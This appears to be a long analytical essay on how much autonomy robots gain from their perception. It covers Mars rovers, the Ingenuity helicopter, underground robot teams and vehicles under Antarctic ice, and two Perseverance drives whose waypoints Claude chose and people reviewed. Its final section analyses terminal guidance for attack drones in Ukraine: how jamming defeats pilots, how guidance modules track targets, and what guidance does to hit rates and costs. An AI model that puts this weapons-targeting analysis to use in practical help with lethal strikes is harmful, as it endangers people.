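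Driving three-quarters of the distance autonomously is still far more than any earlier rover managed. Opportunity drove 2.4 km autonomously in 14 years, about 5% of its total distance.

### Where the extra distance comes from

Autonomy appears to make Perseverance 12% faster. In the figures to December 2025, the rover averages 92.7 metres an hour when it steers itself and 82.5 when it follows a path sent from Earth.

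The earlier breakdown casts doubt on that. All three kinds of driving along a human path averaged between 99 and 109 metres an hour, faster than self-steering. Yet the same paper gives 82.7 for the three combined, which cannot be right because an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. The combined figure covers 87.9 hours of driving, while the parts add up to only 72.9. Without the missing 15 hours, the combined speed would be about 100 metres an hour, and self-steering would be slightly slower. Self-steering and driving along a human path also take place on different ground, since people tend to take over where it is difficult. Verma and colleagues call the speeds comparable, and the data do not support a stronger claim.

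Even matching the speed of human-planned driving was an achievement, because earlier rovers drove 4 to 10 times more slowly overall when they steered themselves. The gear ratio of Perseverance's wheel motors, rather than its computing, now limits its speed to 4.2 centimetres a second.

Autonomy's main benefit is that the rover can drive farther before it needs new instructions. By December 2025, the farthest it had steered itself in one day was 403 metres, compared with 93 metres along a path planned by people and driven without automatic hazard checks. People planning a path in detail rely on pictures from the rover's last stop, which show less of the ground farther away. In the 2022 campaign, they normally planned no more than the first 30 metres this way and left the rest to Autonav. A 93-metre drive takes just over an hour, but the rover's need for warmth, sunlight and radio silence leaves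 about four hours a day for driving. Autonomy lets it use the other three or so. In the earlier delay formula, this means the team can send many more steps for each wait.

A plan sent on a Friday can also keep the rover driving all weekend. In April 2022, although people still set the route and the forbidden areas, the team twice extended a drive before learning where the previous day's driving had ended. The rover kept a record of which leg of the route it had reached, so the planners could resend the old route with new waypoints at the end. The rover covered 699.9 metres in three days this way.

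### Sand, boulders and blank ground

Autonav judges only shape, so people have to mark anything else that matters on the rover's map as a *keep-out zone*, an area the software treats as impassable. Rankin and colleagues list possible sand traps, rocks of scientific interest, sample tubes and helicopters among the things that planners mark. The zones let people control the rover in advance. Nobody can warn it during the drive, so the planners have to foresee what it will fail to recognise.

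Human judgement fills a gap in Perseverance's perception of sand, but people looking at pictures of it can be wrong too. In autumn 2024 the team sent the rover up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees called Summerland Trail. The planners expected an easy climb because the surface looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before, but it was so loose that many drives stopped early. They tried driving across the slope and backwards, and eventually got the rover to firmer ground where rocks showed through. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, meaning the rover moved less than six centimetres for every metre its wheels rolled, and the scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock they wanted.

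Chiu and colleagues want to teach the software to recognise slippery ground. They trained a model on 45 km of Perseverance's driving, matching the ground's appearance with how much the wheels slipped on it. For each patch the model predicts a middle value for slip and a range, and the planner penalises the patch by the larger of the two, so it treats ground where the prediction is uncertain as bad ground. Perseverance has rarely slipped badly, because people and software have kept it away from slippery places, so the record holds few of the examples that would be most useful for training. The team has tested the model on a rover on Earth, with a separate server doing the heavy computing, but not on Mars.

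The software also has trouble with crowded rocks, even though it can measure them well. In *MLNav*, Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022) ran the rover's planner through simulated terrain. It reached the goal every time on easy ground and about 70% of the time on steep or rocky ground. They judged it "still far behind human rover drivers" on the harder ground, where it often failed to find a path even when one existed. This is partly because its safety check is conservative. Autonav had less trouble with the boulders of Snowdrift Peak than these results might suggest, but in spring 2024 the rover reached terrain where Autonav could find no acceptable route, and people steered the rover through by hand for two months.

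Visual odometry has worked 99.83% of the time over the whole mission. But in late 2024, it failed 34 times on a 75-metre stretch near the top of the crater rim, where the ground was so uniform that the software could not find features to follow. Those failures made up 42% of the total up to December 2025. The rover takes about one pair of pictures per metre, so at the average failure rate, we would expect roughly one failure in eight such stretches. The 34 failures had a shared cause, as did those on the sandy drive in the earlier example.

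The failures did no damage because the rover responded by stopping, which cut two drives short. For the third drive, the planners switched off that protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They thought this was safe because the ground had proved firm and the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after rolling its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. After 26 metres it reached more varied ground and the measurements worked again.

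### Letting the rover work out where it is

Small errors in visual odometry add up, so after a long drive the rover's estimate of its position can be off by 35 metres. This makes keep-out zones less reliable, because the rover uses that estimate to stay outside them. Autonav compensates by enlarging the zones when the rover's position is less certain.

On one weekend in the 2022 campaign, the planned route ran between two craters, each with a keep-out zone that grew with the uncertainty in the rover's position. After 470 metres the zones had closed the gap and the rover stopped, as the planners had expected. They compared its new pictures with images from orbit and sent it its corrected position, and it drove through.

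In regular operations, that exchange with Earth can take a day or more. Since February 2026 the rover has been able to do the comparison itself. It takes five pairs of pictures, turns them into an overhead view and searches for the matching spot on a stored orbital map. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 25 centimetres after two minutes of computing. Before using the method on Mars, the team tried it on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right place every time.

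The program runs on a commercial phone processor that the rover originally carried to communicate with its helicopter. The processor's memory has no protection against radiation. Engineers noticed that the memory was damaged when repeated runs on identical data gave positions that differed by up to a millimetre. Maimone and colleagues report at least 46 memory cells that flip from 1 to 0 within seconds, while JPL's announcement gives about 25. New software stops the program from using the known bad cells. The rover also repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. During the first operational use, on 2 February, one run failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave the same position, which the rover accepted.

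Repetition guards against memory faults because a random fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer twice. It would not catch a mistake in the matching, which would recur each time. The 264 earlier stops are better evidence about matching errors, although all of them were on ground the rover had already crossed.

JPL expects the rover to be able to drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth. The old limit was inconvenient, but it also made the rover stop occasionally so people could check where it was. If the team wants such checks in future, it will have to schedule them.

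### Two drives planned by an AI model

People had always chosen the waypoints. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints chosen by Claude, which was used as a vision-language model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the work was divided.

The model received high-resolution pictures from orbit and data on the ground's slope. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 of the values it reported. According to Anthropic's account of the drives, the planners made minor changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the planners divided the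 route more finely there.

During the drive, the rover chose its own path between the waypoints as usual, so its track differed somewhat from the planned one. It had no more autonomy than on any other day. The model ran on Earth before the drive, and people could reject or change its output.

Neither drive was unusually long. In the 2022 campaign, the rover averaged 201 metres per drive on routes that people planned. JPL hopes the model will lighten the planners' workload, but its announcement includes no measurement of this. Two successful drives are also weak evidence of how the rover would handle a bad route. If the model had placed a waypoint behind a boulder, Autonav would have steered around the boulder or stopped. But Autonav would probably have missed soft sand that the model had mistaken for firm ground, so the planners would have had to notice it beforehand.

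## Do the gains hold in the air, underground, under ice and in choosing what to study?

Perseverance's driving software decides how to reach a place, and other software on Mars decides what to measure once the rover arrives. Scientists can say fairly precisely how much the software that chooses measurements has helped, because they know what the instruments would have done without it. The evidence from other kinds of robot is patchier and comes from a helicopter that crashed on Mars, a competition in a Kentucky cavern and a few vehicles sent under Antarctic ice.

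### Picking rocks for a laser

The rover Curiosity carries ChemCam, an instrument that vaporises a speck of rock or soil with a laser to identify the elements in it. After a drive, several hours can pass before scientists see the new surroundings and send instructions. The team used to spend some of that time firing the laser at an angle set in advance, without knowing what it would hit. Raymond Francis, an engineer quoted in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017), said that half of those shots just hit soil.

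Since May 2016 Curiosity has used software called AEGIS to aim its laser after a drive. According to JPL, AEGIS searches a picture from the navigation cameras for edges, joins them into outlines and treats each outline as a possible rock. It measures each rock's size, shape, brightness, orientation and distance, and discards any that the rover cannot safely aim at, for example because the instrument would point too close to the Sun. It then ranks the rest by how well they fit the scientists' profile of the kind of rock they want, and points the laser at the best match.

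*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis et al., 2017) reports that over 2.5 km of driving into new terrain, AEGIS selected the material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without it. Over the first four years the figures were somewhat lower, at more than 86% with AEGIS and less than 20% without it.

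This is a large gain over a weak baseline. The figure for blind targeting is an expected rate, not the result of a side-by-side trial, and nobody compared AEGIS with scientists choosing from the same picture. Scientists would probably choose at least as well, but too late to use the hours after the drive. ChemCam also collected more data with AEGIS. Its average rose from 255 laser shots per Martian day to 311, an increase of 22% (JPL says 25%), though other changes to the mission may have contributed.

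Perseverance has used AEGIS since 2022. By 11 May 2026 the software had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. Some of these targets changed what the scientists did next. One had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured, which led to a follow-up campaign. Measurements of other AEGIS targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the Perseverance team was looking for, so the team drove on without spending time on a sample.

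### Deciding where to look longer

PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, chooses what to study at a smaller scale. It maps the elements in a patch of rock by shining X-rays on one tiny spot at a time and recording what comes back for ten seconds. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) explains that a common scan covers 5 by 7 millimetres in 2,337 spots and takes about ten hours. Recording every spot for 30 seconds longer would add more than 19 hours. But the rarest minerals may occupy only a few spots (nine in one scan), and nobody knows where they are until the scan is under way.

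PIXL's software therefore decides after each spot whether to stay. It reduces the X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, most of them giving the strength of the signal in a band linked to one element. These form a vector ψ. Most of the rules that scientists have sent to the rover consist of a second vector, w, and a threshold, β. The software records for another 30 seconds if

(w · ψ) / (|w| |ψ|) > β

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It depends on the pattern of the 22 numbers, not their overall size, so a weak signal with the right pattern can still trigger the rule. Random noise shrinks relative to the signal as the square root of the recording time, so recording for 40 seconds instead of 10 makes the signal √(40/10) = 2 times clearer. The scientists usually allow 45 long recordings per scan, or 22.5 minutes.

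Lawson and colleagues checked the rules against full analyses made on Earth, using scans from 2023.

| What the rule looked for | Spots above the scientists' threshold | Of those, spots that triggered the rule | Other spots that triggered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 128 | 126 | 19 |
| Phosphorus | 58 | 54 | 22 |
| Titanium | 29 | 25 | 31 |
| Carbonate | 556 | 68 | 85 |

The carbonate rule missed 88% of its targets, and more than half of the recordings it triggered were on spots below the threshold. It made these errors because PIXL cannot detect the X-rays that carbon gives off. Analysts on Earth infer carbonate partly by comparing the signals from the instrument's two detectors, but the software on Mars adds the signals together and loses the difference between them.

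The software also cannot reserve time for something it has not yet detected. In one scan, it used up its 45 long recordings about halfway through. Simulations showed that three later spots would have triggered a rule for zirconium, an element the scientists particularly wanted.

The scientific benefit was modest. The extra recordings as much as quadrupled the time spent on rare minerals, which let the scientists discard some false readings, such as zinc and yttrium in one rock. They revealed no new trace elements of interest, and most of the main measurements stayed the same within their margins of error. But the extra recordings took 22.5 minutes, enough time to enlarge the scan by only about 6%.

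People can predict PIXL's choices unusually well because simulations on Earth reproduce them exactly. The team can therefore test a new rule on old Martian data before sending it. It is harder to tell why PIXL made a choice, because it reports that it made a long recording but not which rule triggered it. To find out, the team has to run the data through each rule separately.

### A helicopter over bare sand

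Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than two kilograms, travelled to Mars with Perseverance and in April 2021 made the first powered flight on another planet. NASA had planned up to five test flights in 30 days, but the helicopter made 72 in almost three years, the last on 18 January 2024.

People planned each flight as a series of waypoints, but Ingenuity had to fly itself because radio signals take too long to travel between Mars and Earth. Its final flight, for example, lasted 32 seconds, far less than a signal takes to reach Earth. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how the helicopter combined three sensors to track its motion. An inertial unit measured acceleration and rotation, an altimeter measured height, and a downward-facing camera tracked features on the ground, much as in Perseverance's visual odometry. A Kalman filter, which gives more weight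 to more reliable measurements, merged the three into one estimate.

The camera mattered because inertial measurements drift. To get speed from acceleration, the software adds up many small readings, along with their errors. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared becomes a speed error of half a metre per second after ten seconds, which is about as fast as Ingenuity could safely be moving sideways when it landed. The camera normally corrected the drift, as long as it had ground features to track.

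Engineers had designed Ingenuity's tracking for flat ground strewn with pebbles. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The little helicopter that could’*, they sent it on increasingly ambitious flights and eventually into a featureless area. SpaceNews reports that, according to its engineers, the navigation system was starting to struggle on Flight 70 and triggered an emergency landing on Flight 71. Ingenuity hit the sand with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit, without apparent damage.

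Flight 72 was a short vertical hop to determine the Ingenuity helicopter's location. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the software could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter landed hard on the slope of a sand ripple while moving fast sideways, and most likely pitched and rolled so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

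The investigators called this the most likely of several explanations. They had only limited data from the flight, plus photographs that arrived six days later. They could not rule out that wear, or hidden damage from Flight 71, had weakened the blades enough to break just before touchdown. They were more confident that the bland terrain had degraded the navigation, perhaps together with the slopes.

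When Perseverance's visual odometry failed on uniform ground later that year, the rover could stop and wait for advice, but a helicopter in the air cannot. Even after a vertical hop, a helicopter needs a good estimate of its sideways speed to land safely.

Human piloting was never an option, so the crash is not evidence that Ingenuity had too much autonomy. The team could have kept the helicopter over pebbly ground, but it had already flown more than 14 times as often as planned, and the team learned where its navigation breaks down. By Flight 72 the team also had fewer options, because the helicopter was already among the ripples and any flight had to start there.

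Ingenuity's software assumed the ground was flat. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) presents a method that drops this assumption, for a proposed larger helicopter that would fly over cliffs, craters and steep slopes. This should help with slopes, but a camera still needs visible features to track, and smooth sand has few. The investigators recommended improving navigation over such terrain as well.

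### Robot teams underground

The Subterranean Challenge was a three-year competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, each team had an hour to search an unknown course for 40 objects, including backpacks, drills and mannequins standing in for survivors. A team scored a point for naming an object correctly and locating it to within five metres. Rock blocks satellite positioning and weakens radio signals. Only one person per team, the supervisor, could manage the robots.

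*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning team's walking and flying robots, which scored 23 points. The team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also scored 23 but lost on a tie-breaker, the time of the last detection. Even the best teams missed 17 of the 40 objects.

The robots made most of the moment-to-moment decisions. CSIRO's robots built maps, chose which unexplored openings to enter, divided tasks among themselves and returned when their batteries ran low. The supervisor could mark an area as a priority, send a robot to a particular point, order it to drop a radio relay or steer it directly. CSIRO's team found that the robots worked best when they acted on their own within priorities set by the supervisor.

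Teams also needed the supervisor to recognise objects. CSIRO's engineers had made their detection software very sensitive so that it would miss little, which led to many false alarms. The rules allowed only 45 reports for the 40 objects, so a person checked every detection before submitting it. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that another team, MARBLE, scored 18 points. Its supervisor intervened manually five times, and seven of the 18 objects came from images showing the robot's view. The team's communication link was better than it expected, and the supervisor could have seen much less on a worse one.

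The number of robots under one supervisor is a poor measure of how well a team did. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) reports that team CoSTAR brought eight robots to the final. In the one run that went as planned, they travelled 1.63 km in 30 minutes and found 11 objects, 55% of those on the course. In the run that counted for the prize, the robots' locomotion systems failed for reasons unrelated to the decision-making software. The team blamed the pandemic, which had kept it away from its laboratory and robots. The same team has run ten robots with one operator in a limestone mine.

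Every team in the final had both a supervisor and autonomous robots, so the scores cannot show what each contributed. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that separated the two, using CSIRO's system. Two expert operators carried out 12 half-hour searches, each with 16 hidden objects and three or four robots. In half of the searches, the operator could direct the robots at any time. In the rest, the robots explored on their own, but the operator still had to confirm what they detected.

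| Course and operator | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, apparently counting two objects confirmed after time had run out. With either total, most of the difference comes from one pair of searches, in which an obstacle had created a narrow passage. In one search, the undirected robots failed to explore much of the area beyond the passage, while in the other an operator got the robots through. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80.

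An operator therefore helped little on a routine course but a great deal at one difficult spot. Operators steered the robots for an average of only about two minutes in a 30-minute search. But they found directing the robots significantly more demanding than watching them, and they took longer to submit the objects they had reviewed. One operator also recalled an earlier cave search in which people who distrusted the robots took control, rolled them over and damaged them.

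The experiment was small, and its courses were fairly easy. The researchers had placed the radio relays beforehand, and even the undirected robots found 82% of the objects. In four earlier searches of natural caves, the same team's robots and operators found only 16 of 44 objects. An operator might matter more in caves like those, if the radio link reached the robots at all.

### On a cable or alone under the ice

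An ice shelf is the floating edge of a glacier. Scientists want to know how quickly the sea melts it from below, but up to a kilometre of ice blocks communication with a robot in the water underneath. The robot needs either a cable or enough autonomy to find its own way out.

Icefin, a slim vehicle developed by American researchers, is connected to the surface by a cable. Its crew melts a hole through the ice, lowers the vehicle into the sea and steers it from the surface using its cameras and sonar. In early 2020 a team used it under Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, near the line where the glacier lifts off the seabed and begins to float. The pilot can turn back for a second look at anything interesting, and the scientists receive the data during the dive. But the cable limits how far Icefin can travel from the hole, and each new site needs a new hole and a camp on the ice.

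Ran, a seven-metre vehicle owned by the University of Gothenburg, swam without a cable. In 2022 scientists programmed it to dive under the Dotson Ice Shelf, also in West Antarctica, and scan the ice above with sonar. According to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, it travelled more than 1,000 km in 27 days and reached 17 km into the cavity. EAS Newsletter's *A New View of How the Ocean Melts Antarctica’s Ice Shelves* explains that it mapped the ice from about 50 metres below. The survey produced the first detailed maps of a glacier's underside. A cabled vehicle would have needed many boreholes to cover the same area, because the cable would have limited its range from each one.

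In January 2024 Ran made several successful dives under Thwaites. On the expedition's last planned dive, it made a long trip under the ice and did not appear at the programmed meeting point. *Underwater Droid AUV "Ran" Has Gone Missing Under An Antarctic Glacier* reports that the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones and found nothing.

The university's accounts of the loss give no cause. Ran might have suffered a mechanical failure, hit the ice, lost track of its position or become trapped, and no published evidence favours one of these over the others. The loss therefore cannot be counted as a failure of either perception or autonomy. The lack of a communications link made the loss harder to investigate. Ingenuity's engineers had flight data and photographs of the broken blades, but Ran sent nothing back and nobody has found its wreck. The university still thinks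 the approach is worth the risk. University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says a successor, Ran II, will arrive in the winter of 2026/2027.

Much simpler robots have also crossed the Dotson cavity. *Stochastic Guidance of Buoyancy Controlled Vehicles under Ice Shelves using Ocean Currents* (2024) describes four floats that University of Washington scientists released at the edge of the shelf in 2019. The floats could control only their depth. Occasionally each one bumped against the seabed and the underside of the ice to measure the height of the water between them, then settled three-quarters of the way down. Currents carried all four in and, after several months, back out. Together they travelled hundreds of kilometres.

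The four floats, cheap robots of the kind Brooks and Flynn proposed, survived where an advanced robot was lost, but this is weak evidence of reliability. If each float had a 30% chance of being lost, all four would still survive about one time in four (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The floats also did a different job from the advanced robot. They measured temperature, salinity and currents wherever the water took them, and could not have mapped the ice in detail along a chosen route. Their weak perception was enough because they only had to decide how deep to float, and bumping into things was part of the method.

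### What happens when perception fails

Ingenuity's crash is the clearest case, among the failures with a known cause, of people giving a robot a task that its perception could not support. More freedom to decide would not have helped, because the software lacked the information to decide well. The carbonate rule on PIXL had the same weakness, but the only loss was some scanning time. So how well a robot must perceive before people can safely let it decide depends partly on what happens when its perception fails.

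Some robots have fallbacks that keep the setback from an error small. Perseverance can stop, a robot stuck in a tunnel can often wait for its supervisor, and AEGIS can waste a few laser shots on a dull rock without harming the rover. Ingenuity's fallback was an emergency landing, which depended on the same speed estimate that had failed. A free-swimming vehicle under an ice shelf cannot surface to get help. Robots like these two need more dependable perception than a rover does, or a fallback that uses a different sensor.

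Too little autonomy also causes losses, but they are less visible because they leave no wreckage and lead to no accident investigation. Before AEGIS, Curiosity often waited for hours beside rocks it could have measured. It has since taken 56 extra laser shots a day, which gives a rough idea of how much the mission had been missing.

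## Do armed drones that steer themselves hit more often?

Unlike Ingenuity, an attack drone in Ukraine is often within ten kilometres of its pilot, who could steer it all the way to the target if nobody jammed the radio link. But both sides do, so some drones have *terminal guidance*, onboard software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen.

Terminal guidance probably makes drones hit more often, but the evidence on the size of the improvement is poor. The most widely quoted figures, a rise from 10–20% to 70–80%, come from interviews, and other sources report a much higher baseline hit rate for piloted drones.

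### How a pilot loses the drone

The most common attack drone in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its front camera. Most FPV drones carry an explosive charge and fly straight into the target. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. He explains in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) that, to save money, these drones have no compass, satellite receiver or other navigation aid. If the pilot loses contact, the drone cannot find the target.

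The link consists of two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer transmits powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. The drone's position makes a large difference, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot and a jammer have equally powerful transmitters and are 10 km apart, with the jammer next to the target. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. At 200 metres from the target, the jamming is about 2,400 times stronger than the pilot's commands.

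Even a small jammer can therefore protect the vehicle that carries it. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. The study describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Larger jammers, powered by generators, disrupt links over a much wider area.

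Pilots can also lose contact without any jamming. As a drone descends towards its target, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot. Jajcay's team sometimes dealt with this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that momentum would carry it there, but this made it hard to hit anything as small as a doorway. Even when the link holds, there is a delay of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

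All these problems are worst at the end of the flight, but a drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. Software that can steer it for that long can get it through a small jammer's zone.

### What the software takes over

Drone makers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, then flies the drone towards the target area by hand while watching a display of how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link starts to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. Once the pilot has found a target and locked on to it, the software flies the final descent, but the pilot can still make small adjustments to the drone's path if the link is working.

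The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module with a camera and a small computer that does the same job. CSIS puts its price at about $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch, and a red square appears around the target on the screen. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps adjusting the target's outline.

The software can follow an object in this way without identifying it. The simplest version stores the patch of the image that the pilot marked and searches each new image for a similar patch. It would follow a haystack the same way it follows a tank. Because the pilot identifies the object, the software needs only modest perception.

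Some products also recognise objects. The maker of one system, ZIR, told CSIS that the system can identify infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, lock on from 1 km away and hit vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h, with a precision of about 90 cm. These are the company's own claims. A drone that recognises targets could also choose among them, but Bondar found that the software in use typically left that choice to a person.

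The systems are less good at choosing where on a vehicle to strike. Ukrainian operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of its aim point, so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the thin armour that a skilled pilot would aim for. The pilot chooses the target but does not control the drone for the last few seconds, and cannot correct a wrong choice once the link has gone.

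Long-range drones can instead fly parts of their route autonomously and leave the final approach mainly to a person. Ukraine's Lyutyi, which attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, works this way. One operator described a target more than 1,250 km away.

### Who supplied the figures

Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that units can often succeed with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. She attributes the percentages to "multiple interviewees" from Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed that the figures were correct. Some of the companies she interviewed sell the software. Their agreement shows that the figures were widely believed, but not that they came from counting flights.

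CSIS doesn't define success where it gives the percentages. It could mean reaching the vehicle, exploding on it or disabling it. CSIS also doesn't say whether the guided and piloted drones faced similar targets, weather and jamming, or had equally good crews. Its term "autonomous navigation" is broader than terminal guidance. For example, the VGI-9's cruise control doesn't need to perceive the target, yet CSIS credits it with significantly improving the chances of success. Some of the gain may therefore come from very simple automation.

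The choice of baseline matters even more. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report from November 2024, quotes a Ukrainian official who said in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time. For new pilots, the rate could be as low as 10%. CSIS gives 10–15% for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones and 30–50% for highly skilled operators. Both sources give a range of roughly 10–50%, but the official places most units near the top and CSIS places most missions near the bottom.

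If guided drones really hit 70–80% of the time, they hit 3.5 to 8 times as often as drones with a 10–20% hit rate, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as drones with a 30–50% hit rate. Terminal guidance may well help beginners most, because it removes the hardest part of flying. CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. According to Jajcay, a basic course for Ukrainian FPV pilots takes about five weeks, which he doubted was long enough.

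The official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024 predicted that AI-operated drones could reach hit rates of around 80%. Eight months later, the CSIS study reported nearly the same number as a result. The prediction may have been accurate, or interviewees who had heard it may have repeated it. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still cited the CSIS figures as evidence that AI was making a measurable difference.

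Early use was also selective. Ukraine's deputy defence minister told Reuters in 2024 that the armed forces were using the systems in a targeted way in special operations. Better crews and carefully chosen targets would raise the hit rate, while heavy jamming around valuable targets would lower it. Jamming also makes hits harder to count, because a drone that has lost its link cannot send back a picture of the impact. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, which makes guidance software, said that for this reason his company could not always confirm strikes, but that it knew of three tanks its systems had definitely destroyed.

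### A check against one team's log

Jajcay kept statistics on his own team's flights, which makes his article the most useful evidence on piloted drones. He counted a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly, struck it and exploded. By that standard, 43% of flights succeeded, but the rate fell to between 20% and 30% if he included missions the team had turned down because of weather, technical faults or interference.

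His log also gives a rough idea of how much terminal guidance could have helped. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the flights, friendly jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. The other 63 flights in every 100 included 43 hits, a rate of 68%. If guidance had saved every flight lost to jamming and interference, and those flights had hit as often as the others, the team's overall hit rate would have risen from 43% to 68%.

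In about 10% of flights the drone struck the target but its charge didn't explode, which no steering software can prevent. Even if guidance had eliminated every other failure, these duds would have limited the hit rate to about 81% (43 out of 53). Drones as unreliable as Jajcay's could therefore reach 70–80% only with almost perfect guidance. That rate would be easier to reach if CSIS's interviewees counted duds as successes, or if the guided drones were better built.

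The log comes from one team in one sector, and another weapon had already hit most of the team's targets. Stationary wreckage is easier to hit than a moving vehicle, so other teams may have had lower rates. Jajcay estimated that fewer than one in ten missions delivered a precise strike that no other weapon could have made.

### Drones and dollars per hit

The hit rate determines how many drones a unit uses. If each drone has a probability p of hitting and the attempts are independent, the expected number of drones per hit is

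1/p

At a hit rate of 10–20%, a unit needs five to ten drones per hit on average, and at 70–80% it needs about 1.3 to 1.4. At the official's 30–50%, it needs two to 3.3 drones. CSIS's "eight or nine" drones correspond to a hit rate of 11–13%, near the bottom of its range.

An average is little use to a commander who needs to be fairly sure of hitting a particular vehicle. To have a 90% chance of at least one hit, a unit would have to set aside 15 drones at a hit rate of 15%, five at 40% and two at 75%.

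The average cost of a hit is the cost of each attempt divided by the hit rate. Jajcay puts the materials for one FPV flight at about $500. The table adds $100, the top of The Fourth Law's price range, for a guidance module.

| Drone and assumed hit rate | Cost per attempt | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, 15% | $500 | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| Piloted, 40% | $500 | 2.5 | $1,250 |
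| Guided, 50% | $600 | 2.0 | $1,200 |
| Guided, 75% | $600 | 1.3 | $800 |

A $100 guidance module adds a fifth to the cost of a $500 drone, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, for example from 40% to anything above 48%. The case for buying it therefore doesn't depend on the CSIS figures being right, but they matter more for expensive modules. If guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, any module under $2,000 lowers the cost per hit. If it raises the rate from 40% to 75%, the limit is about $440.

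The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful here, as it was for the rover on sand. Suppose half of all targets have a jammer that stops every piloted drone, and piloted drones hit the other targets 40% of the time. The overall hit rate is 20%, so if attempts were independent, a hit would take five drones on average. But an unprotected target takes 2.5 piloted drones on average, and no number of them will hit a protected one. In that case, guidance puts new targets within reach as well as saving drones. Vovchuk told Reuters that his company's software had made it possible to hit jammer-protected targets that had previously cost too much to attack.

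Even a drone that hits a vehicle may not disable it. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, cites data from Ukrainian special operators showing that it takes 10 to 15 FPV drones on average to disable a heavily protected armoured vehicle. Russian crews add metal screens and rubber layers that can keep a charge from doing serious damage. Software that hits such a vehicle more often, but in less vulnerable places, could bring little benefit. To illustrate with invented rates, if a skilled pilot hits 40% of the time and disables the vehicle with 70% of those hits, 28% of the drones succeed. If a guided drone hits 75% of the time but disables the vehicle with only 40% of its hits, 30% succeed. At the prices above, the guided drones would cost about $2,000 per disabled vehicle, compared with $1,800 for the piloted ones.

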